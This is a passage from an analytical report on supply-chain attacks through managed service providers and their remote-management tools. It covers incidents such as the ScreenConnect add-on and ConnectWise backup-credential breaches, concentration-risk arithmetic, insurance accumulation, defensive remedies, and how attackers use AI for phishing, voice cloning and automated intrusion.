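Five years later, attackers reached providers' customers through RMM+, an independent developer's extension for ConnectWise's ScreenConnect. Technicians use ScreenConnect to see and control customers' computers remotely. RMM+, which some providers had installed, allows other programs to operate ScreenConnect without a technician at the console.

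On Wednesday 11 November 2026, an intruder used several providers' ScreenConnect consoles to install rogue copies of the software on at least 288 computers at 48 organizations. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports Huntress's finding that about a third of the computers received a rogue copy within ten minutes and all of them within about 90 minutes. Each copy gave the attacker a separate way into the computer that would still work if the provider changed its passwords. Huntress named the attacker's toolkit SCKit. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that at least six providers were affected and that nobody had publicly linked the campaign to ransomware by 12 November.

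Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, a ScreenConnect extension that relied on a single shared key instead of ScreenConnect's accounts and two-step verification. In two versions, the key gave no protection if the provider had never set it. Most of the installations Huntress looked at seemed legitimate, "usually added for a project and left in place." A provider could therefore require two-step verification from every technician and still have a way around it, perhaps because of a project that had ended years before.

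It was still unclear a day later how the attacker first got in. A Huntress spokesperson said the evidence pointed to stolen credentials or the hijacking of technicians' sessions (Greig, 2026, *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*). Researchers at another firm, Blackpoint Cyber, found that the toolkit could also exploit a ScreenConnect flaw for which ConnectWise had released a fix in September. The add-on is the best-supported explanation of how the commands reached so many computers, but it may not have been the attacker's only way in.

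ConnectWise disabled RMM+ and four related extensions in about 400 providers' environments. It could do this only where it hosted ScreenConnect itself, so it had to ask on-premises customers to disable the extension themselves, as Kaseya had done in 2021. ConnectWise announced these steps late on Wednesday evening, hours after the 90 minutes had ended. The steps could stop the attacker from using the extension again, but the company warned that they might not remove software already installed on customers' computers.

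The toolkit also contained code for moving from a customer to the provider. If a technician connected to an infected computer, the code would try to steal the technician's session and use it to reach other customers. Every such attempt had failed in the logs Huntress had checked so far. But Greig reports that in several cases the malware spread within a network after a technician connected, and ConnectWise saw signs that some technicians' own computers might be compromised. A technician who connects to an infected machine to repair it could therefore spread the malware.

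### A provider's own access: the Korean asset managers

In the late summer of 2025, attackers breached GJTec, a South Korean provider that managed servers for asset managers, firms that invest other people's money. GJTec had privileged remote access to the servers of more than 20 of these firms, according to CybersecAsia. Korean media reports cited in Cybersecurity Help's *South Korea’s financial sector hit by Qilin supply-chain ransomware attack* said that more than 20 asset managers became victims after the breach.

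The ransomware gang was Qilin, which probably has Russian origins and, like REvil, works through affiliates. *The Korean Leaks*, by the security company Bitdefender, raises the possibility that one of the affiliates was a North Korean state group. Bitdefender discovered the campaign while preparing its monthly figures, when it saw that South Korea had far more ransomware victims than usual, and traced the cluster to the compromise of a single provider.

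GJTec's rights over its customers' servers gave the attackers enough access, so they did not need a flaw in a management product used around the world. It is much less clear how they obtained those rights than what they did with them. They used double extortion, which means stealing copies of a victim's files as well as encrypting them, then threatening to publish the copies. Qilin published the stolen data in three waves, starting on 14 September. Good backups rescued Progressive's customers, but they would not have helped an asset manager whose client files were already on a leak site.

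### What limited each attack

| | Kaseya, July 2021 | SCKit, November 2026 | GJTec, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Flaw in the management software | Weak add-on to the management software | The provider's own access |
| What customers' systems trusted | Commands from the provider's VSA server | Commands from the provider's ScreenConnect console, including those sent through the add-on | Logins by the provider |
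| What the attackers reached | Fewer than 1,500 organizations through fewer than 60 direct victims | 288 computers at 48 organizations through at least six providers | More than 20 asset managers through one provider |
| What limited the spread | Kaseya's and DIVD's warnings, after which most servers went offline | How few providers had the add-on, then ConnectWise's decision to disable it | The size of GJTec's customer list |

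In all three cases, the attackers appeared to be the provider, so the customers' computers or servers accepted them. Neither a stronger password nor a more suspicious receptionist at the dental practice would have stopped any of these attacks.

The number of possible victims differed widely among the three cases. A flaw in VSA put every provider with an exposed on-premises server at risk, about 2,000 firms according to DIVD's scans. The add-on exposed at most a few hundred providers whose systems ConnectWise hosted, plus an unknown number that ran ScreenConnect themselves. Stolen access to GJTec exposed only GJTec's customers, though that narrower reach can still suit an attacker targeting a particular industry.

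The attackers also reached far fewer systems than they could have. The fewer than 60 direct victims amount to under 3% of the roughly 2,200 VSA servers reachable from the internet. The ransomware reached every customer at Progressive, whereas the SCKit attacker installed software on an average of six computers per organization. The attackers may have stopped where they did because of their plans or how quickly they expected a response, and neither case shows how bad a similar attack could be.

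Vendors could stop further spread only on systems they hosted. Kaseya turned off its cloud within about an hour of the first warning, and in November 2026 N-able took its hosted systems offline after a researcher published flaws in its product. For on-premises servers, they relied on each provider reading a message, and on 2 July 2021 many of the people who should have read it were leaving for a long weekend. In the Korean case, no vendor could shut off access centrally. Each asset manager would have had to cut off GJTec itself, which required knowing that someone else was using GJTec's access.

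## Concentration risk and how to calculate it

In July 2021, ransomware reached all 80 customers of Progressive Computing, a managed service provider, on the same afternoon. Some of them would probably have been attacked separately in other years without a shared provider, so the incident does not show that they would have done better alone. A fair comparison between using a provider and managing without one has to include concentration risk, the risk that many organizations suffer losses together because they depend on the same provider or tool.

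Suppose two towns have 80 small firms each. In the first, every firm looks after its own computers and has a one-in-80 chance of a ransomware attack each year, whatever happens to its neighbours. In the second, all the firms use one provider, and their only risk is a one-in-80 chance each year that an attacker takes over the provider and encrypts everything. Both towns average one attacked firm a year. The first will seldom have more than three in a year and can find technicians to help them. The second will probably go decades without an attack and then need help for all 80 firms on the same day. Losses that tend to happen together, like the second town's, are called correlated losses.

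In practice, a managed service provider usually lowers the average number of incidents per customer and raises the correlation between customers' incidents. It installs updates sooner than a busy office manager would and notices strange sign-ins, so fewer customers have incidents of their own. But because its customers share tools and technicians, each new customer adds to what a single stolen login could reach.

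*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses the actuarial terms "idiosyncratic" for risks that strike firms independently, "systematic" for risks from a shared weakness, such as a flaw in common software, and "systemic" for risks that spread from firm to firm, including attacks through suppliers. The Kaseya attack was both systematic and systemic, because many providers ran the same flawed product and the ransomware passed from each provider to its customers.

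### A worked example

This example uses invented figures for 1,500 small firms. If each firm runs its own systems and has a 4% yearly chance of a serious incident, independently of the others, the expected number of incidents per year is 1,500 × 0.04 = 60. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is the square root of 1,500 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 8.

Now suppose that all 1,500 firms come to depend on the same management tool. Better upkeep halves each firm's own risk to 2%, but there is also a 1% chance each year that an attacker uses the tool to reach every firm at once. The firms then have about 30 incidents in 99 years out of 100, and 1,500 in the other year. The average is (99 × 30 + 1,500) ÷ 100, or about 45 a year. The standard deviation is about 146, nearly all of it due to the year when every firm is hit.

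| | Each firm alone | All firms share a tool |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own yearly risk | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of an attack on all firms at once | None | 1% |
| Expected incidents a year | 60 | About 45 |
| Standard deviation | About 8 | About 146 |
| Incidents in a one-in-100 bad year | About 78 | 1,500 |

A dentist deciding whether to join would probably consider only the practice's own chance of an incident, which falls from 4% to just under 3%. Whether 1,499 other firms have an incident on the same day does not affect that chance, but it matters a great deal to an insurer or to the technicians who have to rebuild everything.

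Sharing a provider leads to fewer incidents on average only if the common attack is rare. If the yearly chance of that attack is c, sharing produces an average of 30 × (1 − c) + 1,500 × c incidents a year. This equals the average of 60 without sharing when c is about 2.04%, or once in 49 years.

This calculation treats the loss from every incident as the same size, which is hard to believe given Progressive's 17-day recovery. If a loss is twice as large when everyone needs recovery help at once, the common attack counts as 3,000 ordinary incidents, and the break-even chance falls to about 1.01%. At the assumed 1%, sharing has almost no advantage on average (59.7 against 60), and its losses still vary more.

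The same reasoning gives a general formula:

break-even chance = (a − b) ÷ (f × (k − b))

Here a is a firm's yearly risk without the shared tool, and b is its own yearly risk with the tool. The common attack reaches a fraction f of the firms and costs each of them k times as much as an ordinary incident. In the example, f is 1, and k is first 1 and then 2.

### The inputs nobody has measured

Nobody has good real-world values for any of these quantities. The fall from a to b is how much a provider improves its customers' security. Estimating it by comparing firms that have a provider with firms that don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways, such as size. In Britain, businesses with 10 to 49 staff are much more likely to have an outside security provider than those with fewer than ten.

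The chance of a common attack is even harder to estimate from experience. If the true chance for one tool were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such attack in a decade. It would take about 145 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the annual chance was below the 2.04% break-even. The chance for providers is easier to estimate because there are so many of them. If 1% of Britain's 12,867 providers suffered an attack each year that reached all their customers, there would be about 129 such attacks to count each year, but no public count exists.

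The share of firms reached ranged from all 80 customers at Progressive to at most one in 500 of the businesses that depended on Kaseya's software. With f at one in 500, sharing would have the lower average even if a common attack came every year, so the assumption that an attack reaches everyone suits a single provider much better than a tool vendor. Expert estimates fall between the two. Araullo (2025), in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*, reports a study by the reinsurer Munich Re and the modelling company CyberCube, whose respondents thought that a major piece of malware could affect 25% of the world's systems and fully compromise about 15%. With f at 25%, the break-even chance in the example rises from 2.04% to about 8.2%.

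The Kaseya victims' long recoveries suggest that a loss costs more when many firms suffer it together, but nobody has compared their costs with those of similar firms attacked alone, so setting k at 2 is a guess. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, also describes both the likelihood and the size of cumulative cyber losses as uncertain.

### How concentration hides in layers

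Suppose the dental practice becomes unhappy with its provider and moves to a rival that also uses ConnectWise. The move protects the practice from the old provider's mistakes, but a flaw in ConnectWise could still affect it because the same software runs on every computer.

There are far more providers than vendors. Business of Tech (2025), a trade news service, quotes a count by the research firm Canalys of more than 340,000 companies worldwide that offer managed services, of which 96,000 earn over 30% of their revenue from recurring fees. Channel Dive reports the 2025 market shares of the companies that sell them management software, as estimated by the research firm Omdia. ConnectWise had 23.8%, Kaseya 22.5%, NinjaOne 14.6%, N-able 8.4% and HaloPSA 6%. (The article puts the whole market at more than $20 billion, which must be a slip for about $2 billion. Kaseya's $470 million is 22.5%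 of the smaller figure.)

Competition authorities often summarize such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The five leading vendors contribute 1,392. The others hold 24.7% between them, and none can be larger than HaloPSA, the smallest of the five, so they add at most about 145. The index is therefore between 1,392 and about 1,537, below the 1,800 mark above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

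Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two dollars of revenue, picked at random, went to the same vendor, which here is about 14% or 15%. If revenue roughly follows customers, this is also the chance that two customers picked at random depend on the same vendor. Suppose the 1,500 firms in the example were divided among vendors in these proportions, and each vendor had an independent 1% chance of an attack on all its customers. The expected number of incidents would still be about 45, but the standard deviation would fall from 146 to between 55 and 58. If vendors are equally well run, concentration among them does not change the average losses, only how much the losses cluster.

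However, the market may be more concentrated than the index suggests. Omdia's market shares combine remote management software with the programs that providers use for help-desk requests and billing. HaloPSA specializes in help-desk and billing programs, so shares for remote management alone would be different. Some brands also have the same owner, so a provider that switched from Kaseya's VSA to Datto RMM would still be Kaseya's customer, though the two products don't necessarily have the same flaws.

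Vendors can also rely on the same underlying software or services. The index counts two vendors as separate even if both rent servers from Amazon. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the global association of insurance supervisors, warns of hidden correlations, in which many insured firms unknowingly rely on the same code libraries, platforms or service providers.

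Providers change vendors, at least over several years. An analyst in *Kaseya Overtakes ConnectWise as NinjaOne, Halo Gain Ground* (Horton, 2024) describes NinjaOne as having taken customers from its rivals for a couple of years. Kaseya had just ended ConnectWise's 29 years as market leader, but ConnectWise regained the lead within months. Such competition may stop one vendor from reaching everybody, but switching to another tool creates the same dependence.

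### Software monoculture

The best-known warning about shared software is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop and can lose it all to one blight. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. An attack that worked on one computer would work on nearly all of them, and could spread in what the paper called cascade failure.

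Geer and colleagues' most useful distinction is between redundancy and diversity. A second server protects a business when the first one's disk fails, but not when an attack exploits a flaw that both servers have. Only a different kind of system helps then. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published the paper had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, though it said that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently. They pointed out that their reasoning applies to any supplier with similar dominance.

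The market for providers' tools is diverse enough by the 50% standard, because the largest vendor has less than a quarter of it. But a provider that manages every customer with one tool fails that standard, because 100% of its customers depend on the same product.

Few businesses took the advice. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that they were betting diversity would cost more than it returned and be harder to manage. Schneier, one of the seven, still thought monoculture dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but now considered it even more important to protect the systems already in use. Geer extended the original argument in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, written with Jardine and Leverett, which holds that concentration affects the threat and the vulnerability as well as the damage. If so, the 1% chance in the worked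 example would rise as a tool gained customers, because it would become a more attractive target.

### Interdependent security

Monoculture theory explains how losses spread but not why firms fail to prevent them. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked when protection is worth paying for if one's safety also depends on other people's precautions. In their main example, two airlines each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An explosion would cost an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen faces a 20% chance of an explosion from its own passengers' bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, its bags add a further 10% chance. Screening costs 185 and covers only an airline's own bags.

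If the other airline screens, screening saves 20% of 1,000, or 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline does not screen, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs. Both airlines may therefore screen, or both may refuse, and in either case neither gains by changing its decision alone. Both would be better off if both screened, but each needs some assurance that the other will.

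Computer networks are worse in this respect, because a virus can spread from one machine to all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal show that as the number of unprotected computers on a network grows, the benefit of protecting one's own falls towards zero. For example, if each of the 79 other firms that share the dental practice's provider had a 1% chance of passing on an infection, the practice would have a 55% chance of catching one from them, and its own precautions would be worth less than half as much as in isolation.

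Customers of the same provider do not normally connect to one another's networks, so an infection would have to spread through the provider's console or a technician's computer, as the attacker in the SCKit campaign intended. The provider's own precautions therefore determine how much each customer's security depends on that of the others. The provider can also solve the airlines' coordination problem. Kunreuther and Heal observe that one insurer covering every firm could require them all to invest in protection. A provider could do the same if its contracts let it set security rules for all its customers, although its willingness depends partly on who pays for the loss.

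### The insurers' accumulation problem

Insurers have the strongest financial reason to measure correlated losses. Pooling works well when losses are independent. If firms each run their own systems, the standard deviation of total losses is 13% of the average with 1,500 firms and only 4% with 15,000, so a larger insurer can predict its claims more accurately. If the firms share a tool, the standard deviation is about 330% of the average in both cases, so selling more policies to users of the same tool does not make claims more predictable.

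Researchers studied this problem long before managed service providers became a common target. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguished correlation among the computers inside one firm from correlation across firms. A dishonest employee may damage many machines at one firm without affecting other firms, whereas a worm can damage many machines at one firm and also spread to others. Correlation inside a firm affects how much that firm wants insurance, and correlation across firms affects what an insurer must charge. Both kinds of correlation can be high in an attack through a provider, as they were at Progressive.

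Insurers call concentration risk "accumulation risk", the possibility that one event leads to claims from many policyholders at once. A property insurer can reduce it by selling in different places. Florida hurricanes are the largest natural catastrophe risk that insurers cover, yet Florida accounts for only 10.8% of US homeowners' premiums, according to *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues. By contrast, CyberCube estimates that Windows runs on 72% of desktop computers. In CyberCube's simulations, spreading customers across regions cut a one-in-200-year loss by only 2%, whereas mixing firms that relied on different technology suppliers cut it by 37%. Both reductions are outputs of a model that CyberCube sells to insurers, not observed losses.

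A very large event could strain the whole cyber insurance market. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re in which a single malware attack costs insurers a full year of global cyber premiums. Insurers cap their exposure, exclude some events and run stress tests, but Currat and colleagues call these controls imperfect. Most insurers also rely on catastrophe models from the same three companies, so a mistake in one model could lead many of them to misjudge the same risk. Competition is also pushing insurers to cover more. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* notes that some are extending cover for outages at customers' suppliers while prices fall, which adds accumulation risk.

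Moody's, which sells risk models to insurers, argues that existing models do not adequately cover events that cause large losses at a small number of companies with something in common, such as a minor service provider. An attack on 80 customers of one local provider is too small for most catastrophe scenarios, and models of individual losses treat those customers as unrelated. An insurer that covered half of them might not learn that they shared a provider until the claims arrived.

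### When a few well-run systems are safer

The standard reply to worries about concentration is that many small, badly run systems may be worse than a few well-run ones. An unpatched server in the back room of a dental practice is not safe merely because it differs from its neighbours' servers, and it may not differ much. Geer and colleagues recall that the Slammer worm of 2003 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. Firms that run their own systems still use Windows and often delay updates, so some of their supposedly independent 4% risk is already correlated.

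The reply holds on average when the chance of a common attack is below the break-even point, which depends mostly on how much better the shared system is. If a mediocre provider reduced each customer's own risk only from 4% to 3.5%, the break-even chance would drop from 2.04% to about 0.5%, and a common attack once in 190 years would cancel the benefit. The customers, or someone else, must also be able to survive a year in which a common attack happens. A region might reasonably prefer 60 scattered incidents every year to a lower average that includes losing all its dentists and accountants at once.

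Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modelled competing firms that supply infrastructure to financial markets. In the model, competition lowered both fees and security spending, which could leave clients more vulnerable than a single platform would, but clients still preferred several suppliers. A single platform spent too little on security when the market was small and too much when it was large. Managed services are a different business, but the model gives some reason to doubt that merging thousands of small providers would automatically produce the right amount of security.

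### Remedies that limit the spread

A provider can serve 80 customers and still protect them from one another. It can make an attack that affects several of them less likely, reduce the number of customers it reaches, or lower the cost of recovery.

If a technician uses a separate administrator account for each customer, a thief who steals one login can reach only one customer instead of 80. Eight technicians and 80 customers would need up to 640 accounts. The firm could manage that many only with a password vault, which would then need better protection than anything else the firm owns. Separate accounts work best against stolen passwords and hijacked sessions. They would have done little against the Kaseya attack, because the attackers took over the server that sent commands to every customer.

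A provider could limit mass commands to five customers an hour unless a second person approves more. Reaching all 80 of Progressive's customers would then have taken 16 hours. Kaseya acted about four hours after the ransomware began to spread, so the attack might have reached only 20 of them. The limit would have been too high for the SCKit campaign, which reached an average of eight organizations or fewer per provider in 90 minutes. It is also useless if it runs on the server that the attacker controls. A separate system would have to approve each large command, and customers' computers would have to refuse any command without that approval. In an emergency, the second person's approval would let the provider send a fix to every customer within minutes.

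**Independent backups** are backups that neither the provider's everyday logins nor its management software can delete. They do not prevent an attack, but they make recovery possible without paying a ransom. In CyberCube's simulations, Asiedu and colleagues found that moving every firm from basic to advanced backups cut the one-in-200-year loss from widespread ransomware by 48%. The same change cut the loss from a widespread outage by only 22%, because firms often have to wait for the supplier to recover. Backups also do not help with stolen files, as in the GJTec case. JustTech had difficulty restoring all its customers at once, so a provider should also test how long that would take.

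Common ownership can make management and backup tools less independent of each other. ConnectWise, for example, bought the backup vendor Axcient in 2024. A provider that uses ConnectWise for management and Axcient for backup should ask whether one stolen credential could give access to both.

The effect of adding a management tool from a second vendor depends on how the provider uses it. The table uses the same 1,500 firms and assumes that each tool has its own 1% chance of an attack on everyone who uses it.

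| Arrangement | Expected incidents a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One tool for all firms | About 45 | About 146 |
| Two tools, each used by half the firms | About 45 | About 104 |
| Two tools, both on every firm's computers | About 59 | About 205 |

Dividing the customers between two remote-access tools leaves the average harm unchanged and makes the worst likely year half as bad. Putting both tools on every computer gives an attacker two ways to reach everyone, which removes nearly all the benefit of having a provider. Providers can do this by accident, for instance by leaving an old remote-access program in place after switching to a new one. Removing unused tools and add-ons costs little and makes a common attack less likely.

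Deliberately running two tools takes more work, because technicians have to learn both and keep both up to date. A large provider probably has the staff for it. In a firm of 12 people, the extra work could easily lead to more mistakes with each tool, and the time would be better spent on separate accounts and backups.

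## AI-enabled attacks on small organizations and their providers

AI could increase both the risk that a small firm faces on its own and the risk of an attack that reaches all of a provider's customers at once. A provider's protection becomes more valuable if AI mainly helps attackers who target small firms one at a time, but relying on a shared provider becomes more dangerous if AI mainly helps those who break into providers and tool vendors.

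### Deceptive messages

To send the dental practice a convincing false invoice, a fraudster used to have to find out which laboratory it used, who paid its bills and how the laboratory's emails normally looked. That was seldom worth the effort for a business with 20 staff, but a language model can now do the research and the writing in minutes.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of phishing email, a message that tries to trick its reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. Of those who received a generic message, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for messages that human experts had tailored to each person, and also 54% for messages that AI had researched and written alone. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, 56%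 clicked.

With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for AI could easily be 35% or 70%, so the tie with the experts is weak evidence that AI matches them. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance, but it comes from tailoring the message, which people could always do without AI. AI makes tailoring cheap enough to use on a dental practice. Heiding and colleagues also measured only clicks, which cost an organization nothing until somebody enters a password or pays the invoice.

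Losses from email fraud are large, but it is hard to tell how much AI adds to them. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* (2025) counts 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The victims lost $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. These figures cover organizations of every size and frauds with and without AI, and this type of fraud was already common before chatbots.

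Surveys of worry about AI-driven attacks produce much higher numbers. The 91% in the title of WatchGuard's press release is the share of respondents who fear such attacks, and it could be just as high if none of them had ever lost money to one.

A campaign from the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what deception achieves when attackers target organizations individually. Over about ten weeks, attackers tricked staff into completing genuine sign-ins, including two-step verification, and then reused the resulting sessions. They got into Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organizations with "no passwords needed" (Markovic, 2026). Trent reports that Huntress, the security firm that found the campaign, counted 97 compromised accounts and at least 497 successful sign-ins in more than 200,000 attempts. Trent doesn't mention any use of AI, so the campaign is a useful baseline for attacks that use it.

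### Cloned voices and video

Software can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played real and cloned voices to listeners, who took a clone for the same person as the original about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they correctly identified clones only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. These listeners had been asked to judge recordings. A receptionist who takes a hurried call from someone who sounds like the dentist has less reason to be suspicious, but can ask a question that the caller may fail to answer.

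The best-known loss to deepfake fraud was at Arup, a very large engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong sent the fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, according to CNN's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* (2024). Preparing several convincing fakes for one call made sense with that much money at stake. A dental practice is more likely to be targeted with a cheap voice clone than with a staged video call, and there is no good count of how often small organizations lose money to either.

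The provider's help desk may be more exposed to voice impersonation than the dental practice. A technician who resets passwords for 80 customers knows very few of their employees' voices, whereas the practice's receptionist hears the dentist every day.

### More flaws, and faster attacks on them

By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which is good at searching code for mistakes. The firm also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

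When the number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. The 2026 number may grow, because attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw months after its publication. But a flaw normally enters the databases because somebody reported it so that the software's maker could fix it, and many of the 100,000 would have been just as dangerous if nobody had found them. The surge is good evidence that AI finds flaws quickly, but weak evidence that attackers are benefiting more than defenders.

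Speed matters to small organizations because installing updates is their main protection against known flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* report for the first half of 2025 covers flaws newly known to be exploited. Attackers had begun exploiting about 32% of them on or before the day the flaw was published, up from about 24% in 2024. A provider that installs every critical fix within the 14 days that NCSC recommends would still be too late for these. The figures predate the surge of 2026 and do not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not, so they do not show that AI started this trend, though it may have contributed to it.

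Attackers also use AI to collect passwords in bulk. Fadilpašić (2026) describes an AI-assisted campaign that stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days. One organization may own several of these servers, and a stolen login does no harm until someone uses it. But attackers can include a small firm's server in such a campaign as easily as a large firm's.

AI can also carry out much of an intrusion itself. In its *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025*, the AI company Anthropic described an extortionist who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, with some ransom demands exceeding $500,000. The extortionist attacked each organization separately. Fourteen months later, attackers with AI agents reached far more organizations through a single tool vendor.

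### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup breach

ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick, copies the email and files in customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. It needs permission to read nearly everything in a tenant to back it up, and permission to write to the tenant to restore lost data. Like the dental practice's own backup program, it signs in with an application credential.

Most online software vendors use one application and one credential for all their customers, as Fernando (2026) explains in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*. Anyone who holds that credential can enter every tenant that has approved the application. Fernando's guest, the software maker Kelvin Tegelaar, called this kind of application dangerous in an interview recorded on 14 October 2026, the day before the unauthorized sign-ins to ConnectWise's customers began.

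Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, the company's name for a China-aligned group that has stolen data since 2021. According to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), Microsoft made the link because internet addresses published by ConnectWise matched ones it had already seen while investigating the group. The match is fairly good evidence that the two sets of attacks are connected, but the connection to China depends on Microsoft's longer record of the group, which outsiders cannot easily check.

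ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It coordinates AI agents that can run on any AI model and can carry out an attack with little human help, from surveying the target to copying its data. A Chinese security engineer published it as free, open-source software earlier in 2026. After attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions, the engineer announced on 8 October that criminals had misused it and that there would be no more public versions. This did not stop Storm-0940, which targeted ConnectWise's customers a week later. Microsoft has since named six groups that have abused ARTEX, and says they use it to speed up their existing methods.

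Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organizations in industries from aerospace to law. Most of these attempts failed, but in multiple cases the group gained privileged access in an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* that ConnectWise was among the organizations where the group gained such access. It is less clear how the group gained access at ConnectWise or how long that took.

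The attack on customers then moved quickly. Huntress saw ConnectWise's backup application signing in from an unfamiliar address between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). The credential was stored in ConnectWise's own tenant, so customers could not have protected it. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity that day. On 17 October it found that someone had gained access to the application identities in its backup system, and it shut down Cloud Backup and two related services.

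### Tenants tried and tenants entered

Reports of the breach give very different totals, mainly because they count different things.

| What was counted | Number of tenants | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants that the attackers tried to enter | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Tenants where Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers | More than 1,000 | Huntress |
| Tenants where a sign-in appeared to succeed | More than 300 | Huntress |
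| Unauthorized sign-ins confirmed in the first days | 162, then 173 | Huntress |
| Tenants where the attackers went on to make changes | "Multiple" | Microsoft |

Burke (2026) reports in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* that Storm-0940 tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants and that Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX to "reach" that many tenants, which does not establish that it entered them all.

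Huntress provides the best figures for successful sign-ins. It could see the relevant logs for more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise applications, according to Burke's earlier article on the breach. The attackers tried to sign in to about a tenth of these tenants and appeared to succeed in about three in ten of those. The number of break-ins may be lower, because in some cases the application was not present in the tenant and the sign-in gave access to nothing. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026) gives an earlier count of 173 confirmed cases.

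If the attackers had the same success rate in all 2,250 tenants, they would have signed in to about 700. This is a rough guess because Huntress's customers are not a random sample and have paid for extra security. The attackers tried more than 2,250 tenants and entered at least 173, and probably several hundred.

The speed of the attack is also uncertain. Microsoft gives a figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which most press reports repeat for the attack on ConnectWise's customers. But *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) also gives it as the peak rate of an earlier attempt to guess passwords at eight organizations. At 2,900 attempts a minute, trying each of 2,250 tenants once would take 47 seconds. Huntress saw the attackers move from one tenant to the next every few seconds. At four seconds each, 2,250 tenants would take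 two and a half hours, close to the 2 hours and 21 minutes in which Huntress saw the sign-ins. The attackers may have made bursts of many attempts on each tenant, or the 2,900 figure may apply mainly to the password guessing.

### What harm is known

The best-documented harm came from the shutdown. Cloud Backup was unavailable from 17 to 28 October, so customers' new emails and files went without this backup for 11 days. Early reports said the outage affected several thousand providers, and ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, later put the number at just over 2,300 (Kovar, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO: We 'Threw The Big Kill Switch'*). ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had tampered with the existing copies, but some providers had to wait to restore customers' lost files from them.

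Much less is known about what the attackers did inside the tenants. In several, Microsoft found that they had explored the user directory, changed accounts and administrator roles, or added credentials. The added credentials matter most, because they keep working after ConnectWise has replaced the stolen one. In one tenant, a ConnectWise application took about five minutes to give itself the highest administrator role and add new secrets to two other applications, one of them a tool that providers use to manage customers. IntelFusions notes that this happened some hours before the main wave of sign-ins and that Huntress had not established that the same people were responsible.

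Nobody has published a figure for stolen data. Huntress found no sign that the intruders had opened emails or files in the one log it had studied in detail by 17 October, but some kinds of reading leave no trace in the logs. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data. ConnectWise cannot see into customers' tenants, so each provider had to check its own, and ConnectWise held training sessions every two hours, day and night, to show them how.

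Dustin Bolander, who runs a provider and a company that insures providers, told Burke that some organizations still did not know they had been breached and that the true number would never become known. His claim is plausible, though an insurer has something to gain from making it. A practice with no IT staff would have no reason to look for a breach if its provider missed the news or checked badly.

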